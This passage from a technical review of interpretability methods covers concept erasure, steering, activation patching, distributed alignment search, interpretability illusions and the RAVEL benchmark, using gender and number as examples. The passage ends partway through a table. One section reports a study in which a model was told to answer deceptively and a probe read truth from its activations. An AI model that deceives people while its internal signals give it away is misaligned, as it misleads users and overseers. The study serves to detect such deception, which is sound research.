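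Both arguments about use can lead to wrong conclusions here. Suppose a model's choice between "she" and "he" depends only on $p$, not on $g$. LEACE turns each activation into $(0,\, p - 0.6g)$, so the signal for "she" falls from 1 to 0.4 for a female nurse and rises from 1 to 1.6 for a male nurse. Since the output changes, the change argument would lead us to conclude wrongly that the model relies on gender.

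A model might rely on gender but have a later layer that can compute it from all four values of $s$. Its behaviour might then not change at all, and the no-change argument would lead us to conclude wrongly that it doesn't use gender. This is less likely than it sounds, since the later layers were trained on unedited activations and nobody retrains them after the edit.

Two erasers that pass the same check can still give different results. Suppose a model uses only the gender entry to choose a pronoun. After LEACE, that entry is zero for everyone, so "she" and "he" become equally likely, as they should. Mean projection leaves $s$ along the direction (−0.6, 1), so the gender entry becomes −0.18 for a female nurse and +0.18 for a male surgeon, and the model would use the wrong pronoun for both.

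He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable when an attribute and a task label, both with two values, are correlated. No edit can then hide the attribute from linear classifiers both in the whole population and within each task group, unless it also removes everything a linear classifier could use for the task. In the example, $s$ separates women from men perfectly among nurses and again among surgeons. Ranking everyone by $s$ gives an AUC of only 0.64 for gender, below the 0.8 from ranking them by profession, so a check on the whole population would miss the perfect separation within each profession.

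He and colleagues found the same pattern in chest X-rays. After LEACE erased whether a patient had a chest tube, an attack that ignored the diagnosis was worse at detecting chest tubes than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but chest tubes could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis. The geometry applies equally to text, but the size of the effect may differ in language models because these were image models.

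Their alternative is to equalize the averages within each task group. In the example, women and men in the same profession differ by (2, 0), so this removes the gender entry and leaves profession unchanged. A linear classifier can still predict gender from profession, but this doesn't mean the edit failed. To do this in a real model, a researcher has to know in advance which correlated attributes to hold fixed.

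Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about language models in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. If a text used "walk" only in the plural and "goes" only in the singular, the verb alone would reveal the number, so removing all information about number would also remove the identity of the verb. They therefore measure what a subspace contains after breaking its correlation with the rest of the activation. By that measure, LEACE found a single direction that held most of the information about whether an English verb is singular or plural. The researchers could also use this direction to control the verbs that two models produced, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

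### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turn the two worries about erasure into scores. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit removed its target, which matters most for the no-change argument. Selectivity measures how well it spared everything else, which matters most for the change argument. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes.)

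To measure both, they train separate validation probes that play no part in the edit. After a perfect erasure, the validation probe for the target should consider all $k$ labels equally likely. Completeness is

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, \delta(\hat{p}, u)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probe's prediction after the edit, $u$ gives every label the same probability, and $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If a gender probe still says "90% female" after the edit, $\delta$ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. Selectivity compares the prediction for some other property before and after the edit,

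$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{q}, q)}{m}$$

with $m$ the largest distance possible. Reliability is their harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either score is low.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where it should prefer "locks" to "lock". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the property to spare was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". At the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

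| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Writes in the opposite number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Writes in the opposite number, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, so their results differ because INLP erases an attribute's value while AlterRep replaces it. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing fails because it aims for a kind of activation that doesn't occur naturally. Every English sentence has a singular or plural subject, so an activation without any number is unlike those that BERT or the validation probe encountered in training. The low completeness score may therefore be partly due to the probe making unreliable predictions on unfamiliar activations.

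Gender may be an easier case than number because a sentence like "My cousin is nice, isn't" refers to a person without giving a gender. Researchers could check whether erasing gender from "Mary" makes the model treat the name as it treats "my cousin". A high selectivity score also covers only the properties that researchers test, and this experiment tested only one.

### Nonlinear erasure

Some of these problems come from using linear erasers, so a more powerful eraser might seem to be the answer. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder for the purpose. An encoder $e$ compresses the activation, and a decoder $d$ rebuilds it from the compressed code and the gender label $y$. Training minimises

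$$\lVert h - d(e(h), y) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}(e(h), y)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. HSIC measures statistical dependence between the code and the label, including nonlinear dependence, and in theory is zero only if the two are independent. The decoder receives the gender separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it.

The results are much closer to complete erasure. On BERT's activations for short biographies, a nonlinear classifier trained on the codes predicted gender correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always answering "male". Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from roughly 80% before erasure to about 74%. With two versions of the best earlier method, profession accuracy was 56% and 61% at a similar level of erasure.

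But complete erasure must also remove part of anything that correlates with gender. In the nurse and surgeon example, 80% of the women and only 20% of the men are nurses. A code that is independent of gender must produce "nurse" equally often for both, so it can give the right profession at most 70% of the time. Nonlinear erasure therefore loses part of profession when it hides gender, whereas linear erasure kept profession perfectly but left gender recoverable. That loss would change the output of a model that uses only profession, and the change argument would again give the wrong answer. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the erased attribute, and in simulations, more of the information that depended on the attribute was lost as the dependence grew.

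A researcher can use the same autoencoder to change the gender encoded in a vector, by giving the decoder the opposite label. Simai and colleagues did this in Llama-2-7B, on the last vector before the model chooses a word. The model then gave words of the new gender more probability than words of the old one in 99.2% of cases. New classifiers could still identify the original gender from the edited vectors 63% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. After each of three simpler edits, they identified it 89–99% of the time.

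This may be because the simpler edits depend on each person's original gender and so leave a trace of it. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns of a similar effect in a version of LEACE that uses the true labels. This version removes the linear information but can increase the information a nonlinear classifier can extract.

The Llama result shows that the final step from vector to word responds to a gender edit. It can't show whether earlier layers compute gender and use it, because the edit comes after those layers have run.

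### Parts of a probe's direction

Erasing a whole direction removes everything along it at once. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instead broke a probe's direction into SAE features and tested them separately. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, and their probe distinguished true statements from false ones using the model's activations, with an AUC of 0.98.

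With $d_i$ for the direction of SAE feature $i$ and $f_i$ for its strength, the probe's score splits into contributions:

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\, (w \cdot d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 SAE features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures alignment with the probe. They then ranked the features by how much a small change in each $f_i$ changed the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

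They then removed groups of features by subtracting them from the activations. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had much more effect on the probe's own score, so the probe got much of its signal from features that the answer barely depended on.

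Removing the probe's entire direction still changed 18% of answers, and the 16 shared features produced about two-thirds of that effect. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, taking the strengths $f_i$ into account, and ablating these changed 17.6% of answers. The main failure was judging features by the angle of the probe's weights without checking how active the features were.

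The gap between shared and probe-only features was also narrower in the stricter test, where the researchers chose features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half. The shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. In the one breakdown of individual answers, removing them changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 before the edit, so many more answers could change to "False" than to "True". Its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The edit pushed the model towards "False" instead of leaving it undecided. This could be the loss of a truth signal, as Tiwari and colleagues argue, but removing features that simply favour the answer "True" would have much the same effect.

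### Separate circuits for a concept and for the output

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied how a model produces the signal that a probe reads. Circuit tracing normally starts from the next token and works backwards to find the features that made it likely. Their method, concept-targeted attribution, starts from a probe's score instead. For each prompt, they traced both circuits and then ablated the features that belonged to only one of them.

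In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features found only in the toxicity probe's circuit cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Ablating the features found only in the output's circuit changed the next token every time and left the score at 101.8. Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses separate circuits to encode a concept and to generate its output.

The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. Removing the features the two circuits shared lowered the score to 2.9 and changed the token in 67% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features changed neither the score nor the token, so that result shows no separate probe circuit.

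A single next token is also a narrow measure of output. If a prompt quotes an abusive message in a harassment report, the next word may be "removed" whether or not the model has detected the abuse. Detecting it could still affect the text the model generates later. Removing the output-only features should change the next token, because they are defined as the features that made that token likely.

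Neither study tested gender. A model can get gender directly from a word like "sister", but to judge whether a statement is true, it has to recall a fact and compare it with the text. Gender also determines which pronoun comes next, so training strongly pushes a model to connect gender to its output. A gender probe might therefore share more features with the output than a truth probe does. But a gender probe can also use many cues from names that the model may never use as gender, which would make the overlap smaller.

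The results on truth show that a probe's direction can affect a model's answers even when the SAE features most aligned with it have little effect, and the same reasoning applies to other attributes. The percentages can't be assumed to carry over, because the separation already differed between toxicity and truthfulness within one model. Measuring them for gender would require repeating the experiment on pronouns, by splitting a gender probe into SAE features and ablating the shared and probe-only ones while the model completes "Mary is nice, isn't".

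## Setting an attribute to a new value

Erasing gender from "Mary" should make "she" and "he" about equally likely. But damaging the activations can have the same effect, because a model that can no longer use the sentence's context also has little basis for favoring either pronoun. Replacing "female" with "male" tests a more specific prediction, that the model switches to "he". Damage rarely produces one particular wrong answer. If a task has fifty possible answers and the damaged model picks one at random, it gives the predicted answer 2% of the time. With two pronouns, it does so half the time, so a gender experiment needs many prompts to be convincing.

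A new value is also easier to find than no value, because every prompt about John supplies a "male" activation to copy.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adds a philosophical reason for setting an attribute to a new value instead of erasing it. It argues that part of a system represents a property only if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. Changing the gender encoded at the word "Mary" to "male" deliberately creates a misrepresentation. If the rest of the network then treats Mary as a man, the false value explains the mistake. Erasing the gender supplies no false value, so it can't test whether the part can misrepresent gender.

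### Steering

The simplest way to set an attribute to a new value is steering, which requires the researcher to choose what multiple $\alpha$ of the direction $v$ to add. Suppose women's names lie near 3 along the gender direction and men's near −2. A shift of −5 moves Mary to where John usually is. A shift of −10 moves her to −7, a value that no name in ordinary text would produce, so the model's response there is weak evidence of how it processes John. Large shifts are common in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

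When steering works, it shows that later layers respond to $v$, but not that earlier layers write the attribute along $v$. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a direction can change whether the next verb is singular or plural even though singular and plural subjects don't differ along it. The same could happen with pronouns. Near the end of the network, some direction must raise the probability of the word "he", whatever the sentence is about. Adding it to the Mary prompt gives "he" without changing what the model represents about Mary. A shift that also turns "Mary is a mother" into "Mary is a father" would be harder to explain this way.

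### Copying a value from another input

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies the new value from the model's run on another input, so researchers do not have to choose $\alpha$. For example, they can copy the value from a run on "John is nice, isn't" (the source) into a run on "Mary is nice, isn't" (the base). They can copy a whole layer, one attention head, one neuron or the value along a direction.

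Gender bias was an early test case. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio. Causal mediation analysis asks how much of that change passes through one component, the mediator. Let $y(x, m)$ be the ratio when the prompt contains the word $x$ and the mediator has the value it takes for the word $m$. The three effects are

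$$\text{total} = \frac{y(\text{man}, \text{man})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1$$

$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man}, \text{nurse})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1 \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, \text{man})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1$$

To measure the direct effect, we change the word but hold the mediator at its old value. For the indirect effect, we keep the word and patch only the mediator. Suppose the ratio is 0.2 for "nurse" and 5 for "man", and patching one attention head raises the ratio for "nurse" to 0.4. The total effect is 24 and the head's indirect effect is 1. The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total, because components interact.

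Vig and colleagues found that a small share of GPT-2's neurons and attention heads produced most of the indirect effect, and that the strongest heads were in the middle layers. This narrowed down where the model carries the relevant information, but it didn't isolate gender, because "nurse" and "man" also differ in that only one is an occupation, and patching a head copies all the information it carries.

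More recent studies often patch a subspace. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1 70B and other models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had them produce the word. They identified a subspace that persists from the middle to the late layers, spoiled part of the prompt, and restored only the subspace from an unspoiled run:

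$$h \leftarrow h_{\text{spoiled}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{spoiled}})$$

Here $P$ projects onto the subspace. The indirect effect is the resulting rise in the log-probability of the right word. Dividing this rise by the drop that the spoiling caused gives the share recovered. Xu and colleagues also removed the subspace to test whether the model needs it, and removed everything else to test whether the subspace alone is enough. They conclude that the subspace is central to the model's predictions. But it might carry the identity of the next word, which is much broader than a single attribute.

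### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

Causal abstraction uses a small causal model, here name → gender → pronoun, to predict the result of each swap. If the base is "Mary" and the source is "John", the pronoun should change to "he". If the source is "sister", it should stay "she", so researchers can use pairs like this to detect edits that flip the pronoun regardless of the source.

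Geiger and colleagues state the condition for a match between the network and the small model as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $L$ is the network, $H$ the small model and $i$ an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the small model, and $\omega$ translates the interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the small model.

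Researchers first looked for variables in sets of neurons, with limited success. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural method is to decide whether the objects in each pair match and then compare the two results. No set of neurons corresponded to those intermediate results, but the researchers could find both after rotating the activation space.

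Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. A rotation matrix $R$ expresses the activations in new coordinates, and the researcher decides in advance how many of these coordinates the attribute gets. For a base activation $h_b$ and a source activation $h_s$, DAS rotates both, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotates back:

$$\hat h = R^{\top}\big[(I - D)\,R h_b + D\,R h_s\big]$$

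$D$ has ones on the diagonal for the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere. With a single coordinate this reduces to

$$\hat h = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1. Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was.

To train the rotation, the researcher collects many pairs of prompts, uses the small model to work out the right answer $y$ after each swap, and minimises

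$$-\sum \log p(y \mid \text{base}, \hat h)$$

Training changes only $R$ and leaves the language model's weights fixed. DAS is trained on the model's output rather than on labelled activations, as a probe is, so training can end with any direction that produces the required answers.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the small model's. Since accuracy hides how far the probabilities moved, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use a log odds-ratio:

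$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})} \cdot \frac{\hat p(\text{he})}{\hat p(\text{she})}\right)$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability after the swap. If the model gives "she" 80% and "he" 10% before the swap, and 20% and 60% after it, the score is $\log 24$, or about 3.2. A swap without effect scores 0.

CausalGym compares ways of finding the direction $v$ on 29 grammatical tasks, one of which is choosing "he" or "she" to match the subject. For each task, Arora and colleagues used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs. They also gave each method an arbitrary version of the task, where the swap has to produce "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Following Hewitt and Liang's check on probes, they call the difference between the real and arbitrary scores selectivity. The averages for Pythia-1B were:

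| How the direction was found | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Main axis of variation, without labels | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but most of its lead disappears in the selectivity column. It could often find a direction that connected a man in a sentence with the word "dog", even though the two are unrelated. It even found effects in an untrained model.

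### Reading and writing along different directions

Probes and differences of means did about equally well in that comparison, but they can point in quite different directions. Let $\delta = \mu_f - \mu_m$ be the difference between the average activations for women and men. If the activations of both groups spread around their averages in the same bell shape, with covariance $\Sigma$, the log odds that an activation $h$ belongs to a woman are

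$$\log\frac{p(f \mid h)}{p(m \mid h)} = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant}$$

So the best linear probe has the direction $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is the formula behind linear discriminant analysis. It points in the same direction as $\delta$ only if multiplying $\delta$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ leaves its direction unchanged.

Correlated attributes break this agreement. Take the nurses and surgeons from the discussion of erasure, with one entry for gender and one for profession, each +1 or −1, and a correlation of 0.6. The averages for women and men differ by $\delta = (2, 1.2)$. Now add some noise with variance 0.36 to both entries. Among women, the gender entry varies only by this noise. The profession entry also varies because some women are surgeons, which adds 0.64. This gives

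$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = (5.56,\ 1.2)$$

For each unit of gender, the difference of means $\delta$ contains 0.6 units of profession, and the probe's direction contains 0.22. Steering the representation of a female nurse along $\delta$ until the gender entry has fallen by 2 also lowers the profession entry by 1.2, so the edit changes the gender to male but also moves the profession toward surgeon. The same change in gender along the probe's direction lowers the profession entry by 0.43. If gender and profession were uncorrelated, both methods would give the direction $(1, 0)$.

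A probe can give a worse steering direction than the difference of means, because moving along the probe's direction can also change other attributes. Suppose the model stores gender $g$ and an unrelated attribute, age $n$, as $h = (g + n,\ n)$. To read gender, a probe has to subtract the age, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Changing gender without changing age requires moving along $(1, 0)$, which is also the difference-of-means direction. Moving along the probe's direction until $g$ has fallen by 2 raises $n$ by 1.

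In general, reading an attribute requires a direction unaffected by anything else, while writing it requires a direction along which nothing else changes. These directions are the same when the model stores its attributes at right angles. Linear discriminant analysis may have done so badly in CausalGym because $\Sigma^{-1}$ magnifies directions in which activations hardly vary, and copying a value along such a direction changes almost nothing. The penalty on large weights protects ordinary probes from this by roughly replacing $\Sigma^{-1}$ with $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$, which brings the probe closer to the difference of means as the penalty $\lambda$ grows.

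A rotation forces DAS to read and write along the same direction. Grant and colleagues use a more general version that replaces the rotation with any invertible matrix. For one coordinate, the swap becomes

$$\hat h = h_b + (w \cdot h_s - w \cdot h_b)\,u, \qquad w \cdot u = 1$$

The formula reads along $w$ and writes along $u$. In the age example, $w = (1, -1)$ and $u = (1, 0)$ swap gender perfectly. But the formula does not require $w$ and $u$ to be related in the model.

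### A swap that creates the effect it was meant to find

Even a swap along a single direction can join two unrelated things. Suppose an activation has two entries. One carries gender, +1 for men and −1 for women, but no later layer reads it. A later layer does read the other entry, and would respond to a value of 1 by producing "he", but this entry is 0 for every prompt. The source activation for John is $(1, 0)$ and the base activation for Mary is $(-1, 0)$. Patching along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives

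$$\hat h = (-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right)\tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt 2} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The output changes to "he", as the hypothesis predicts, although the model never used the gender entry. Copying either entry alone or the whole activation has no effect. Copying along the diagonal changes the output because it takes a difference measured in one entry and writes it into the other.

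*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov and colleagues, calls this an interpretability illusion and looks for it in GPT-2 Small. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second, so the researchers used DAS to find one direction for this position. They searched the residual stream and the MLP's hidden activations at layer 8. The MLP's hidden vector has four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, so the MLP's output weights must discard most of them.

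In the table, the gap is the difference between the two names' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. If the gap closes by more than 100%, the model on average prefers the other name. The last column gives the share of answers that flipped.

| Place | What the researchers patched | Gap closed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | The DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP | The same direction, without the part the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
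| MLP | The whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | The DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | The same direction, without the part the next readers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream | The whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and copying the whole activation did nothing useful. In the residual stream, all three patches worked about equally well. Makelov and colleagues also traced the residual direction to the attention heads that write it, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

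They found a stronger illusion in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. They could make the model place a landmark in another city by patching MLP layers along one DAS direction for each pair of facts, but copying the full MLP activation had almost no effect. They expect such cases to be common, because many MLP layers sit between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. Such a layer receives the feature, and some direction in its hidden activations could write it back, even if the layer plays no part in the task.

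### The reply, and what it leaves standing

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) Their main argument concerns the test that removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore. They apply it to a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

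$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The signal passes through $h_3$, so the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is a correct answer. But part of that direction, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, contributes $-0.8 + 0.8 = 0$ to the output. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 should give 5, and it does with the full direction, but the reduced direction gives only 1.8. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ would therefore fail the test, even though both sides consider it correct.

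Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They think the search for a direction failed, since the one it found flips only 4% of answers in a model that gets about 92% right. The measure based on the gap exaggerates the direction's effect. If an edit lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the gap closes by half but the answer stays the same. In the experiments on facts, each direction had to work only for the pair it was trained on. Such a direction fits a trivial causal model, "give the source's answer", and probably fails for any other fact.

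The reply shows that the removal test can't prove an illusion, but it doesn't account for the MLP result, where patching along one direction achieved something that copying the whole activation couldn't. For GPT-2's MLP and the two-entry example, copying the whole activation is the more informative check, because the base then gets everything the source had, so a real gender variable should still have its effect.

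The check can miss a wrong direction. In Wu and colleagues' copying network, a patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also turns 1 into 5, as copying the whole activation does, but it works by writing into $h_2$, which is always 0 in normal use. A researcher can't distinguish this direction from the correct one by the outputs alone, and has to look at which hidden entries vary in ordinary runs and which ones the next layer reads. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream for a similar reason. Everything that later layers receive from earlier ones at that point has to pass through it.

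We can also check whether the patched activation looks like one the model produces by itself. The activation $(0, 1)$ never occurs naturally in the two-entry example. But unusual activations are nearly unavoidable when patching. Grant and colleagues give a simple proof using activations that fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the horizontal coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the vertical one from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS applied to a 7-billion-parameter model, produce activations that differ measurably from natural ones.

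Patching a model's activations to change an attribute can make them deviate from the activations the model produces naturally. Whether this matters depends on the claim being tested. Grant and colleagues call a deviation harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive in normal use. Since it's hard to tell which has happened, they add a term to the training objective that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the deviation without making the attribute swaps less accurate.

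### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Not every model stores its variables along straight lines, which is a reason to let DAS use curved coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens if any invertible function is allowed. They call this function the alignment map $\phi$. The swap takes place between $\phi(h_b)$ and $\phi(h_s)$, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into an activation. Their theorem is that some alignment map makes any algorithm for a task fit any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

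- There are countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

For example, suppose a model links each name directly to a pronoun and has no gender variable. Because every prompt has its own activation, $\phi$ can do all the sorting by gender itself, mapping the activation for a prompt about Mary to a representation with "female" in a coordinate reserved for gender. The swap changes that coordinate to "male" and leaves everything else about Mary in place. $\phi^{-1}$ can then map the result to any activation that makes the model produce "he", and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

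Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this using reversible neural networks as alignment maps, which are more flexible than rotations. In a small network that judges whether two pairs match, rotations found the intermediate variables well in the early layers but much less well in the third. The flexible maps fit nearly perfectly in every layer. They also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on a network with random weights.

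The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the same kind of two-name sentences as the work on GPT-2. Flexible maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models with random weights. They also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start of training. The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes that the network can do the task.

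The maps failed when the supposed variable was simply a copy of the first object. IIA stayed around 50%, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues attributed to the limited size of their maps. More importantly, the map also failed when none of the names in the test set appeared in the training set. It had learned how to handle particular names, much as a probe can memorise a label for each name.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. A perfect fit still lets a researcher control the network in terms of the small model's variables, and they accept that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense. But they deny that every such fit explains the network's behaviour, because an explanation should predict what the system does with inputs nobody has tried. For example, if a child has learned to compare relations between shapes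 and faces, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down. A map tailored to the shapes and faces would not predict this. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models handle new versions of a task.

The main test is therefore whether the swap works on new inputs. For gender, this would mean training the swap on some names and then testing it on other names and on words like "sister", where a swap that had only memorised the training names would fail.

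The other defence is to allow only linear maps. As with linear probes, this restricts the search to quantities that later layers can read easily. The Pythia results give some support for this, because linear maps fit better as the model got better at the task. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps. In places these maps also scored higher than the model, so the maps may have learned part of the task too. The restriction would also miss a variable that a model stores in a curved arrangement.

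### Linear maps can also invent a variable

Work published in November 2026 weakens the linear defence. Sutter, Yao and colleagues had Pythia-1B complete sentences under a rule that no English speaker follows. Under this rule, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are". The model doesn't follow this rule, and it handles gender and number correctly and separately.

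They then trained a swap at the subject's last token to try to transfer this imaginary variable. The swap used a rotation followed by a linear stretch of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. On held-out sentences, copying the value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs much more likely. The trained map read from a direction that separates men from women and wrote to one that controls the verb. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

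Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and prove that a linear map can always create one under fairly mild conditions. The conditions are that some direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and each group of inputs is compact enough that swaps within it don't change the answer. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations.

This is harder to catch than the two-entry example. The model uses the gender direction for pronouns, and the verb direction is active whenever a subject is plural, so the patched activation may resemble one that the model produces for some other sentence. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal the problem either, as long as they still separate by gender.

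The same thing happened with a hypothesis more plausible than gender controlling verbs. Researchers had suggested that when Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it computes whether to carry a one. Searching for that variable with rotations failed, but searching with the slightly more flexible map succeeded, and swapping the variable's value changed the tens digit as predicted. Yet when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed both of the map's coordinates, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before.

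They also moved activations to every point in the plane of these two coordinates and recorded the model's output. For ordinary number agreement, the unedited activations already lay in the region where the model produces a verb that matches the subject, singular or plural. For both parasite features, the activations for all the unedited prompts lay in a middle region where the output didn't change. These activations differed from each other along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other diagonal.

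A swap from "she" to "he" could go wrong in the same way. Names may separate by gender because they appear in similar contexts, and some direction near the output favours "he" over "she". A linear map could connect that separation to the output direction even in a model that goes straight from each name to its pronoun, and it would work for new names too. A useful follow-up would be to remove the plane that the map uses. If the model still favours "she" after "Mary", it probably doesn't rely on that plane to choose the pronoun, even though the researcher can use the plane to control it. However, other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for what an edit removes.

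## Changing one attribute without changing others

An intervention isolates an attribute if it changes only that attribute. Replacing Mary's whole vector with John's changes her gender but may also change her age, nationality and job, so it doesn't isolate gender.

### Moving Paris to Japan

The selectivity scores for erasure relied on probes to detect side effects, whereas the benchmark *RAVEL* uses the model's answers. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

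Suppose a researcher thinks that one part of the activation at "Paris" holds the country. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", save the same part, and paste it into two prompts about Paris. After "Paris is in the country of", the model should now answer "Japan". After "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". With $k$ attributes, the scores for a target attribute $A$ are

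$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr(\text{the answer about } A \text{ matches Tokyo})$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr(\text{the answer about } B \text{ still matches Paris})$$

and the overall score is their average. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so it scores 50%. Replacing the whole vector can't do much better, because it changes everything. A method therefore has to score well above 50% to show that it has separated anything.

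Few of the methods did so in the original 2024 tests on Llama2-7B:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
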